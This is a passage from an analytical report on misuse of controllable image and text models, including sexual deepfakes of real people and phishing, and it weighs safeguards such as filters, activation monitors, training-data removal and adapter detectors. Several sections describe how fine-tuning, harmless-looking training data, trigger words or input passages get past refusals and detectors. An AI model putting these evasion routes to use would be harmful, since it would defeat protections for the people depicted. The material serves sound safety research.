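He and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of the task. They then deleted some claims from each list and had the model write a new text from the shorter one. Each text fits its own list but does not fit the other, which gives pairs of better and worse answers for preference training. The average F₁ score on the stricter task rose from 69.1% to 91.0%.

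In one test, models were told to write biographies in which a famous person's name had been swapped for another's, so that Oscar Wilde, for example, became the discoverer of quantum mechanics. PIC-LM scored 81.0%, GPT-4o 74.6% and the original Llama model 23.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% because it consistently declined to write the falsehoods, and the test counted refusals as failures.

He et al. acknowledge that PIC-LM is more likely to produce false, toxic or harmful text when its input contains such material, bypassing the refusals it learned in safety tuning. They argue that uncontrolled toxic output would be worse, and that ordinary safety tuning is easy to get around anyway. Because PIC-LM's content comes visibly from the user's input, they say, safeguards can focus on checking that input and the user's intent.

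This defence is strongest for dangerous knowledge, because a model that adds nothing to its input can't teach the user anything new. Someone who already has a list of harmful claims gains only better prose. GPT-4o's score also suggests that people could get much of this from an existing model, at least for false biographies.

The claim about visibility is less convincing. The company running the model can see the input, but a reader sees only the finished biography, which doesn't show where its claims came from. The input also doesn't account for everything in the output, since only 28% of PIC-LM's texts on the stricter task matched their lists perfectly. When software fills the list from web pages, as in one of the applications that He and colleagues tested, the user may not have chosen the claims.

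Checking the input is also difficult. A filter can catch an obvious threat, but it can't easily tell whether a claim about a private person is true. Because He and colleagues published PIC-LM's weights, anyone can run the model without a filter.

He et al. compare the risks of PIC-LM with those of uncontrolled toxic output, which mostly harms users who didn't ask for it. But a model that repeats whatever it is given can help a user harm someone else. If that user wants a defamatory biography, the relevant alternative to PIC-LM is a model that refuses to write one. He et al. call full user control "an extreme stance" that may not suit every application.

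The false-biography test is only indirect evidence of how PIC-LM responds to harmful requests. A more direct test would give PIC-LM and the original Llama model the same harmful requests, with and without a list of claims. If PIC-LM complied more often even without a list, its training would have weakened refusal in general, as harmless fine-tuning did in other Llama models.

### Removed concepts that come back

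Developers of image models sometimes try to make a trained model forget a concept, such as nudity or a particular person's face, by adjusting its weights. Later fine-tuning can bring the concept back. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers removed the concept of cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model. Cars reappeared, even in response to a prompt for a photo of an airplane. In another experiment, the researchers removed ten celebrities, and some of them also returned after fine-tuning.

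If training on pictures without cars can make the model draw cars again, it must have kept information about them. The concept was suppressed, meaning ordinary prompts no longer produced it, but not fully removed. Testing with prompts alone can't distinguish suppression from removal, because the model would fail to draw a car in either case. Guo and colleagues found something similar in language models, but there the surviving information concerned refusal, so restoring it made the model safer.

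Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer models and removal methods may behave differently. Leaving a concept out of the original training data avoids this problem because there is nothing to recover, although someone can still add the concept with an adapter.

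## How much of the harm would have happened without the added control?

Some of the fake pictures, slanted articles and phishing emails described so far would have existed anyway, because people could have made them with older tools or a plain prompt. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which is the harm a technology adds beyond what was already possible. The paper is about open-weight models, but the steps work equally well for control methods.

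### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual images of real people:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals or groups make sexual images of public figures or of people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People have long used Photoshop for this. By 2020, users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier machine-learning tools.
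3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** People can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a specific person. Once someone shares the result, non-experts can use it much more easily than Photoshop.
5. **Ask how easily new defences could reduce the risk.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of circulation isn't feasible. Acting against models tailored to sexual images is.
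6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing models that are already public, even if future ones have strong safeguards.

They judged the marginal risk considerable in this case. In early 2024, they judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, but they expected such judgements to change as models improved.

For a control method, the quantity of interest is

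added harm = harm with the control − harm without it

The harm that would have happened without the added control includes whatever the same people would have done by other means. Suppose 100 people make fake nudes with a new editing tool, and 70 of them would otherwise have used an existing website or edited the photo by hand. The tool adds 30 cases, plus any extra harm in the other 70 from more realistic or more numerous pictures.

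*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. The results depend heavily on the experts' estimates, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the models.

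According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't include such a baseline. They also argue that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune the model or find new jailbreaks. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If each of five new tools adds 10% to the harm possible with the one before, every release looks minor, but the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Comparisons with last month's tools and with the tools of 2021 can therefore both be correct but give very different answers.

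### Older and newer ways to fake a sexual image

The figures below come from different years and markets, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | Pictures of the person | Skill | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | One or more | High | At least two weeks for a difficult film scene | $500–1,500 or more for that scene |
| Face-swapping software | A few to many | High for a realistic result | About a week for one custom order | $87.50 on average for a custom video |
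| New adapter | About 20 or more | Moderate | 15 minutes of training in one tutorial | About $6 for a paid sexual request on Civitai |
| One-photo editing | One | None | As little as 15 seconds | $0.64 on average for an image |

The first two rows draw on *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a study of what was then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. The manual figures are one moderator's guess about a scene that seemed too hard for AI, and an ordinary photo would take far less work. The face-swap average comes from only 58 posts that mentioned a price.

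The last row comes from *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which examined 20 websites that undress the person in an uploaded photo. The paper describes the gap between $87.50 and $0.64 as a collapse in barriers. That comparison overstates the fall in price, because $87.50 is the price of a custom video and $0.64 is the price of a still image. The fall in the skill required is clearer. Face-swapping took expertise or the money to hire someone who had it, while the websites require only an upload and a click.

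Software could make a fake nude of a woman from one photo before Stable Diffusion. The DeepNude app did this in 2019, although it couldn't produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on women. The newer methods probably made the results more convincing and more varied. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes early models as inconsistent in quality and realism, and nine of the 20 websites also offered to put the person into sexual positions or videos.

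Adapters and one-photo tools seem to put different people at risk. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and classed 55.8% as depicting non-celebrities. Using detection software, they attributed 36.4% of the fully generated pictures of celebrities to SDXL, but only 18.2% of the fully generated pictures of other people. Most private individuals have no adapter made of them, and Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the many SDXL adapters of celebrities that users can download.

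They contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and infer that abuse has shifted towards private individuals. The comparison is weak evidence of a shift, because MrDeepFakes had banned requests for non-celebrities and the 4chan board had no such rule. Their classifier was also right only 88% of the time, and it may have counted lesser-known celebrities as private individuals.

Skill still limits some users. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a different 4chan community and found 17,702 requests for images between June and November 2025. Only 62 of these, or 0.4%, were fulfilled in a reply. Cui and colleagues found matching images for 22.6% of requests on the board they studied. Automatic methods can miss replies, so both figures may be too low, but most requests evidently went unanswered.

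Thousands of people asked strangers for something that a website sells for less than a dollar, perhaps because they wanted it free, wanted a better picture, or distrusted the websites. In this community, 30% of reactions to links for commercial undressing tools were negative, while 89.7% of reactions to shared adapters were positive. So its members saw a benefit in finer control.

People who lack the skill can also hire someone who has it. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a freelancing site, including offers to train custom sexually explicit adapters. Many sellers were aiming at platforms such as OnlyFans, so some of this work may involve invented people or customers' own likenesses.

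### What caused the rise after Flux?

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump in "Celebrity" models on Civitai in August 2024 to Flux, which made better pictures than earlier open-weight models and had a design that took fewer resources to customise. They call efficient fine-tuning the main driver, noting that 80% of the celebrity models were LoRA adapters.

That percentage covers the whole period from November 2022, so it can't explain a change in August 2024. People were already training adapters for Stable Diffusion before Flux. Hawkins and colleagues give training times and hardware requirements only for Flux. They would need the same figures for Stable Diffusion to show that Flux reduced the time or hardware needed for control.

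A third explanation is that a popular new model attracts users, who upload adapters of every kind. The monthly counts can't rule this out because they don't include total uploads. If all uploads doubled and celebrity adapters doubled too, Flux would have had no special effect on depictions of real people.

Some of the data suggest that popularity is not the whole explanation. Among the Civitai adapters that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, 35% of those for Flux depicted real people, compared with 11% of those for Stable Diffusion. The Flux share also rose steadily between August and December. But the researchers found these adapters by searching for names containing terms such as "Flux" or "SD". Someone remaking an old celebrity adapter for Flux may well put "Flux" in the name to distinguish it from the earlier version, which could inflate the Flux share.

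Much of the jump in the number of adapters may also come from people remaking old ones. Adapters rarely work with a new base model, so people have a reason to retrain them, which raises the count even if nobody new is depicted.

Better data could separate these explanations:

- **Popularity:** monthly uploads of all adapters, sorted by subject and base model. If popularity were the only cause, adapters of real people would grow no faster than adapters of cars or drawing styles.
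- **Remaking:** the number of different people depicted each month, and how many of them already had an adapter.
- **Control:** a test in which researchers train adapters of consenting volunteers on both base models, with the same photos and training time, and ask viewers to rate the likeness.
- **Image quality:** viewers' ratings of realism in the same test, recorded separately from likeness.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that users don't choose models for image quality alone. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, the Stable Diffusion family still accounted for 42.4% of fully generated pictures and Flux for 15.3%. If these users cared most about image quality, the older models should have lost more ground. But the figures leave out edited photos and come from a single forum more than a year after the jump.

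For now, the rise after Flux is good evidence that a new base model can quickly lead to more adapters that depict real people, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to easier control.

### Targeted text

A person can write a targeted message unaided, ask a general chatbot for one, or use a specialised method such as an adapter. The chatbot makes the largest difference to the time and effort required. In the German phishing experiment, automated emails got fewer clicks than a researcher's but took a fraction of the time to write.

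The specialised methods add much less. In the persuasion experiments, selecting replies with a reward model brought a small Llama model roughly level with GPT-4o, which anyone could already prompt. The method therefore adds little, except for someone who has to avoid commercial services. It is unknown how many clicks the German team's adapter added.

Existing defences also matter. Spam filters, for example, may stop a phishing email whoever wrote it. Studies often leave these defences out. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The phishing study and the disinformation study both omitted existing defences and evidence of marginal risk.

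A direct test would compare emails written by people, by a model given a plain prompt and by a specially trained model, each sent to a comparable group. It would need to count how many emails got past the filters and how many were clicked. For propaganda, the equivalent test would measure changes in readers' beliefs, since more articles don't necessarily reach more people.

### Is control the decisive change?

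The argument that added control was the decisive change is strongest for private individuals. Hardly anyone would pay a professional hundreds of dollars for a fake nude of a classmate, and face-swapping software worked best with plenty of footage, which is usually available only for celebrities. A tool that needs one photo and costs less than a dollar removes both obstacles. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, about 75% of 16,876 requests were for people who were not celebrities.

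This shows that the demand exists now, but not that the tools created it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that people on the same board used to ask for Photoshop fakes. Counting those older requests by target would show whether private individuals became more common targets as the tools improved.

Others could reply that intent and distribution matter more than any particular method. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how posting on three other sites changed after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. For each site, they combined activity in unrelated sections to forecast posting in the deepfake section without these events. Posting exceeded the forecast by about 3,300 posts a week on the 4chan board and 737 on another site. On the third site,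 posts tagged as AI-generated exceeded it by 103, while two related tags showed no significant change.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the rise on the second site began before the bill passed, and 4chan had just recovered from an 11-day outage. Still, the results fit the view that people who want these images look for another source when one disappears. They are weaker evidence about the effect of control, because the events removed a place to share images but left the tools available.

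Distribution also brings in people who might never have looked for a tool. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 5.7 million visits from mainstream social media to sites and apps with undressing tools. A quarter of the traffic to the ten largest of these websites came from search engines. But easy control and wide distribution reinforce each other, because an advertisement for software that takes weeks to learn would attract few casual users.

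A more sceptical view is that control is too unreliable to add much. GenCtrl found it fragile even for simple properties, and a MrDeepFakes moderator warned buyers that cheap fakes were poor. That may hinder an automated campaign, but someone making a single picture can simply try again. If one attempt in five is good enough, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

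At $0.64 an image, ten attempts cost $6.40. A fake can also humiliate someone even when viewers can tell that it is fake.

The evidence that added control caused harm that would not otherwise have happened is strongest for editing single photos of private individuals. For celebrities, adapters made abuse easier, but face-swapping had already made it possible with more effort. For text, most of the change came from capable general models that follow plain instructions.

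### What restricting control would cost

A fair comparison would also measure the benefits of control the same way as the harms, by asking what people could have done without it. An illustrator without a pose map can still draw the pose, and an editor can simplify a text by hand, so the benefit is the time saved or the work that would otherwise not get done.

Some of the clearest measured effects of added control come from safety research. Activation Transport sharply reduced toxic output, and FK steering made rare toxic text common enough for testers to study before release. Both methods need deeper access to the model than prompting allows, so a rule that blocked such access would hinder outside safety researchers as well as abusers.

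The closest example for accessibility is An and Han's token scores, which brought a large gain in rewriting text to a requested reading level. A language model graded the results, so they don't show that more people understood the text.

One measured benefit for artists is lower cost. ControlNet, trained on one consumer graphics card, matched a depth-map system that others had trained on a cluster. Training at that scale makes new kinds of control affordable for small studios, but the comparison doesn't measure how much better or faster artists work.

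Kapoor and colleagues describe further benefits of customisation but do not measure them. A hospital or bank can adapt an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company. Other developers can improve a model in languages its original developers neglected. Some researchers also need models without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

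How much legitimate work a restriction blocks depends on what it covers. Removing adapters that depict real people without their consent wouldn't affect pose maps, style adapters or toxicity research, though it would remove some parody and fan art. Banning open weights or all fine-tuning would block far more, and people would still have the models they've already downloaded.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal risk framework has no way to weigh benefits against harms, and that it leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model. There is no obvious common unit for the time a tool saves an illustrator and the harm a fake nude does to a teenager, and the people who gain from a tool are usually not the people it harms.

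## Which technical safeguards work when users can modify or steer the model?

Which safeguards work depends mostly on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add checks around it, but in a downloaded model any protection has to be in the weights and survive further training. A site that hosts adapters can inspect or alter each file before anyone downloads it, but it doesn't control how people run them.

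### Hosted models

Input and output filters are usually classifiers. Output filters matter more when users have fine control, because an innocent prompt can become harmful when combined with an uploaded photo. Some services compare each picture with a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can't catch newly generated pictures, which are not in any database. A filter for new pictures has to judge their content.

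Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, 1% would get past both, and a user who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a provider also has to detect repeated attempts and close the accounts responsible. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a euphemism that gets past one filter may also get past the other.

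Filters only work if the operator installs them, and most of the Hugging Face apps that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited had none. Installed filters can also fail. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRAShield* that, in a small trial, Civitai's online generator produced prohibited pictures from harmless adapters.

Photo-editing services can also refuse to edit recognised people, refuse sexual edits of anyone, or ask users to prove that a face is their own. Face recognition mainly protects celebrities, because the software needs reference pictures of everyone it should recognise. A rule that covers every face gives a user's classmate more protection, but it also stops some adults from editing pictures of themselves.

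A provider that sells fine-tuning can scan the customer's training examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which customers got past such scans with data that looked harmless. Even an honest customer's data can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues found with 100 ordinary examples. Scanning is therefore safer when the provider also tests the fine-tuned model and, if necessary, repairs it with extra safety training.

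The provider can also monitor the model's activations. In the simplest version, it stores a direction v that represents a concept and computes the score v · h from each activation h. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a refusal or a review. This takes little extra computation, since the model computes h anyway. Beaglehole and colleagues' detector of invented facts did much better than GPT-4o reading the text alone, but that test didn't involve users trying to evade detection. Fine-tuning can change the activations, so a provider would have to recheck the monitor on each customised model.

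### Removing data before training

For open-weight language models, the most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The other filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier so that harmless biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

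The filtered models performed much worse on the removed topics, scoring no better than chance on one type of test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Substantial protection remained after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a group with a larger budget might still succeed.

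Filtering didn't help when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, because the filtered models could use it to answer well. The added harm may be small, since the user could have read the passage without the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted service could make use of this by leaving the knowledge out of the model and letting only trusted customers look it up.

The same approach works much less well for images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposal to remove all pictures of children from the training data. Removing only abuse images isn't enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult nudity may combine them. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss 6 million in a dataset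 that contained 100 million.

For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, testing whether the filtered models could still draw a child wearing glasses. Prompting alone succeeded with high probability within 12 tries, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. A small amount of later training removed most of the remaining protection. Later training could also add the concept to a model whose training data had contained no children.

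Filtering also made the models less useful. They were less likely to draw a playground when asked for one, or a young woman when asked for a "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out images of children offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

The two results are compatible. Expertise in biology consists of many separate facts that a model has to relearn one by one. DreamBooth needs only a few pictures because a new visual subject is often a variation on something the model can already draw.

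### Changing the model after training

Removing knowledge from a finished model is cheaper than training a new one, but the protection is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones:

h_new · h_old ≈ 0

The later layers then can't easily use the information. On unmodified models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering and had similarly small effects on general ability. It also stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, though not filtering. Models with both protections did best overall, but none withstood retraining combined with a dangerous passage in the prompt.

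Concepts removed from an image model can return after fine-tuning, so concept removal makes more sense on a hosted service, where users can't retrain the model. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Civitai uses a form of concept removal in its online generator to prevent child abuse images. This safeguard doesn't cover the adapters that people download from the site.

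Another approach tries to make the weights themselves resist modification. In one version, developers simulate an attack during training and adjust the model so that the attack achieves less. Roughly, they minimise

loss on useful tasks + λ · harmfulness after the simulated attack

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. The difficulty is that a real attacker can choose a different attack, or just train for longer.

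Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which had extra defences of various kinds. They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only modifications that cost the model at most a tenth of its score on an academic exam. Every model could still reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. The best of the extra defences lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but cut the exam score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. (About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.)

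Some defences may still help against accidents and weak attacks. One defence reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against deliberate attacks. Another cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model when Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and mostly harmless data, but it failed against the full-strength version of the attack.

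### Why an adapter's label isn't enough

Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image adapters on a large platform to see how much uploaders disclose. Only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% listed little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

A complete record can still be misleading because the uploader controls it. An uploader can also train an adapter that seems harmless until the prompt contains a particular word. The records showed possible signs of this for only 22 adapters, which combined a rare trigger word with training on ordinary pictures to preserve normal behaviour. That combination also has legitimate uses, as in DreamBooth. Even an accurate label doesn't show how people will use the adapter.

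An alternative is to load the adapter and examine the images it generates, but this is slow and depends on guessing the right prompts. Testing for child abuse images this way is also illegal in many places, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose.

### Finding abusive adapters without making pictures

An adapter's weights contain evidence of what it learned. Recall that an adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to the model's own weights. Africa and colleagues start from the simplest case, in which the adapter has learned one subject:

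ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here x is the input to the layer. The vector a determines which inputs activate the adapter, w is the direction it adds to the output, and γ is the strength. If a = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 2, then for the input (5, 7), aᵀx is 5 and the adapter adds 2 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). Halving γ would give (3, 4), which is half as long but points the same way. An uploader who changes the trigger word changes a, but w has to stay much the same for the adapter to draw the same subject.

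Real adapters are more complicated, so the software uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the strongest output direction in each layer. It joins these directions into one long vector, which it passes to a simple classifier. The process doesn't require a prompt, an image or a graphics processor.

Africa and colleagues tested the method only on harmless adapters, using the age of the people depicted as a stand-in for abuse. It distinguished adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random member of the target group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding noise to the weights or storing them less precisely made little difference. On 60 adapters that hid the subject behind a trigger word, AUROC fell to 0.83 on average but was still 0.96 for children.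 (The paper gives chance as 0.33 here, but chance for AUROC is 0.5.) Two other evasion methods were moderately effective, and the researchers withheld the details.

The age detector also made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters of unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. Its main limitation is that it only detects depictions of children, which aren't necessarily abusive. A site would also need evidence of sexual content, and the researchers don't claim that their results apply to adapters that combine the two.

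Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, tested real abusive adapters, which they accessed through authorised organisations. Their method, Gaussian probing, runs random noise through the model with the adapter loaded and averages the activations over many samples. It stops before producing an image. A classifier then compares the averages with those of known adapters.

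The method caught all 18 abusive adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. These samples are small, so the results are compatible with missing up to 15% of abusive adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the long run, and up to 4% for Flux. Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary non-sexual adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for Flux. The Flux rate may be higher because the researchers could use only 4 noise samples for it, compared with 512 for the other models. The detector also flagged about 2–4% of adult sexual adapters, but some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

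### What the error rates mean for 100,000 adapters

Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of them are abusive, and the detector catches all 100. The number of false alarms is the false-positive rate times the 99,900 harmless adapters.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged adapters that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% |

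At the Flux rate, 98% of the flagged adapters would be harmless. Checking these false alarms alone would take about 700 hours at ten minutes each. The Flux rate matters most for many sites, since 69% of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey were for Flux models. The 100 abusive adapters are an assumption, and a higher number would improve the last column.

Flags are also hard to check when reviewers can't generate images. A flag is therefore a good reason to hold back an adapter and look at other evidence, such as the uploader's history, but not to accuse someone automatically.

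Requiring a second detector to agree would reduce false positives. If two detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, both would flag only about 10 harmless adapters out of 100,000. Real errors overlap, but Africa and colleagues found that their method and Gaussian probing make partly different mistakes. On a test with seven kinds of harmless subject, the two scored 0.975 and 0.986 alone and up to 0.995 together. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes combining several image-free checks, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

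### Finding what an uploader didn't disclose

A detector for one kind of abuse can't show a moderator that an adapter secretly depicts, for example, a particular actor. Qiu and colleagues address this with SCOPE (October 2026), which searches for a prompt that reveals what an adapter has learned. Africa and colleagues examine w in the formula above, while SCOPE is used to examine a, the inputs that the adapter responds to.

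SCOPE first scores words and phrases by how closely they match the adapter's strongest input directions. It combines the best ones into prompts, then repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring prompts and varies them. It generates pictures only after this search, five for each shortlisted prompt, with and without the adapter. It ranks prompts higher if their pictures are consistent, resemble those from other shortlisted prompts, and differ from the base model's. Given an adapter of Brad Pitt but not his name, the search produced a jumble of words containing "brad" and "pitt".

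Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the pictures each method found and the true subject, with 0 as a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best other method that also started without hints. In a yes-or-no test with one right and one wrong concept for each adapter, SCOPE's precision and recall were both 98%, which implies a false-positive rate of 2%. At that rate, a platform that checked 100,000 adapters for one concept would get about 2,000 false alarms.

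Meaningless trigger words made the search harder. On a matched set of adapters, they raised the average distance from 0.129 to 0.252. That is still below the 0.3 cutoff that Qiu and colleagues use for a match, but some individual adapters presumably exceeded it. The team also trained adapters to evade SCOPE by spreading the learned change over more directions. SCOPE missed only 4% of those that still drew their subject properly.

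These results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. SCOPE is untested on Flux, which has a different design. The search uses only English words and looks for one main concept, so it can miss a secondary one. Qiu and colleagues stress that a failed search doesn't show that an adapter is harmless. Because SCOPE generates pictures, a site can't use it on an adapter suspected of producing child abuse images. It is better suited to finding undisclosed real people.

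### Editing adapters before sharing

Chen and colleagues consider a different problem, in which someone shares an adapter for a harmless purpose and other people misuse it. With LoRAShield, the owner names a forbidden concept, such as nudity, and the platform edits the adapter before publishing it. A language model supplies synonyms and opposites of the concept. In simplified form, the software then looks for a new adapter ΔW′ that minimises

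‖(W + ΔW′)c_bad − (W + ΔW)c_safe‖² + η‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖²

Here c_bad and c_safe are the vectors for the forbidden words and for harmless ones. The first term makes the model respond to a request for nudity as it would to a harmless request. The second term keeps the new adapter close to the original, and η sets the strength of this term. The full method also makes the edit robust to small changes in the weights.

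In one test, the average score from a nudity detector fell from 0.63 to 0.02. Across six combinations of model and adapter, the average scores started between 0.28 and 0.74 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.13. Images matched ordinary prompts almost as well as before. Because users often combine adapters, Chen and colleagues also added five others, one at a time, including one that changes how much clothing people wear, and the score never rose above 0.08.

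Editing took about 14 seconds per adapter. At that speed, one graphics processor could edit 100,000 adapters in 16 days, which a platform could afford. Older methods for removing a concept from a whole image model took between about six minutes and eight hours.

The evidence is weakest for nude images of real people, the misuse that matters most. The nudity scores come from adapters for drawing styles, and the adapter for a real person, Donald Trump, was tested with blood as the forbidden concept. The only test of nudity with a real person's adapter was an informal trial on a celebrity. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the protection survives further fine-tuning, but they expect that fine-tuning would spoil the adapter's normal use. They acknowledge that a determined person could train a new adapter on pictures made with the protected one.

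LoRAShield also depends on nobody else having the original file, so it can't restrict copies of an adapter that people have already downloaded. The maker of an abusive adapter has no reason to ask for the edit, but a platform could apply it to every upload.

### Protected photos and watermarks

People can also try to protect their own photos before posting them. Protective software adds a small change δ to a photo x:

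x′ = x + δ, with no pixel changing by more than a small amount ε

A protective perturbation is a small change to a photo that people hardly notice but that makes an image model misread it. An adapter trained on such photos may then produce a poor likeness, and an editing tool may produce a distorted picture. The protection is usually tailored to particular models, so it may not work on new ones, and ordinary resizing or compression can weaken it. It also does nothing for photos that are already online or that friends post. Since many editing tools need only one photo, a single unprotected picture can be enough for misuse.

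Watermarks work on the output instead. A common method for text uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, then slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one half. In text without a watermark, about half the tokens fall in the favoured half, and the chance that at least 130 out of 200 do is less than 1 in 50,000. Image watermarks hide a similar statistical pattern in the pixels.

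A watermark can help a platform label a picture or help an investigator trace it to a service, but even a perfect watermark does not stop a fake nude from humiliating the person in it. Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, heavy editing can damage an image watermark, and someone who runs an open-weight model can often turn watermarking off, even where the law requires it. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a picture is real.

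## What do hosting platforms and laws now require?

Rules against sexual images of real people can apply to the tool, to making an image or to sharing it. A rule on the tool might stop a company from offering an undressing app. A rule on making applies to the person who uses the app, even if nobody else sees the picture. A rule on sharing applies only once someone posts or sends the picture.

| Measure | What it regulates | Who has to comply |
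|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | Tool | People who upload models |
| Hugging Face's content policy | Tool and sharing, on its own site | People who upload models and apps |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Tool, and some making | Suppliers and professional users |
| EU duty to mark AI output | Tool | Suppliers |
| US Take It Down Act | Sharing | People who post images, and platforms |
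| UK offences | Making and sharing | Individuals |
| UK removal rule | Sharing | Platforms |
| Planned UK ban on nudification tools | Tool | Suppliers |

### What the platforms changed

Before May 2025, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but hosted adapters that could make them. That month, it banned all models of real people. The company attributed the ban partly to new AI laws in the United States and Europe, and it was also under pressure from its card payment processors. The Take It Down Act had become law days earlier and gave platforms a year to prepare for its removal rules.

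The effect of Civitai's ban is hard to measure because the counts before and after it used different methods. Wagner and Cetinic counted roughly seven times as many adapters of real people on Civitai as a journalist later traced to Hugging Face, and others may have gone to sites that nobody checked. Even so, the ban probably made these adapters harder for casual users to find.

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. After AI Forensics found hardly any safeguards in the site's image-editing apps, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive on 30 July 2026. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published the letter. Hassan is the committee's ranking member but signed the letter alone. She asked the company to explain by 20 August how it reviews apps before they go public, how many it had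 found that could make such images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one.

Her letter also cites Hugging Face's earlier comments to the magazine *WIRED*, in which the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. That may be true of a site with so many apps written by other people, but Hugging Face could still test the most popular image-editing apps, as AI Forensics' prototype does, or require an output filter in any app that edits photos of people.

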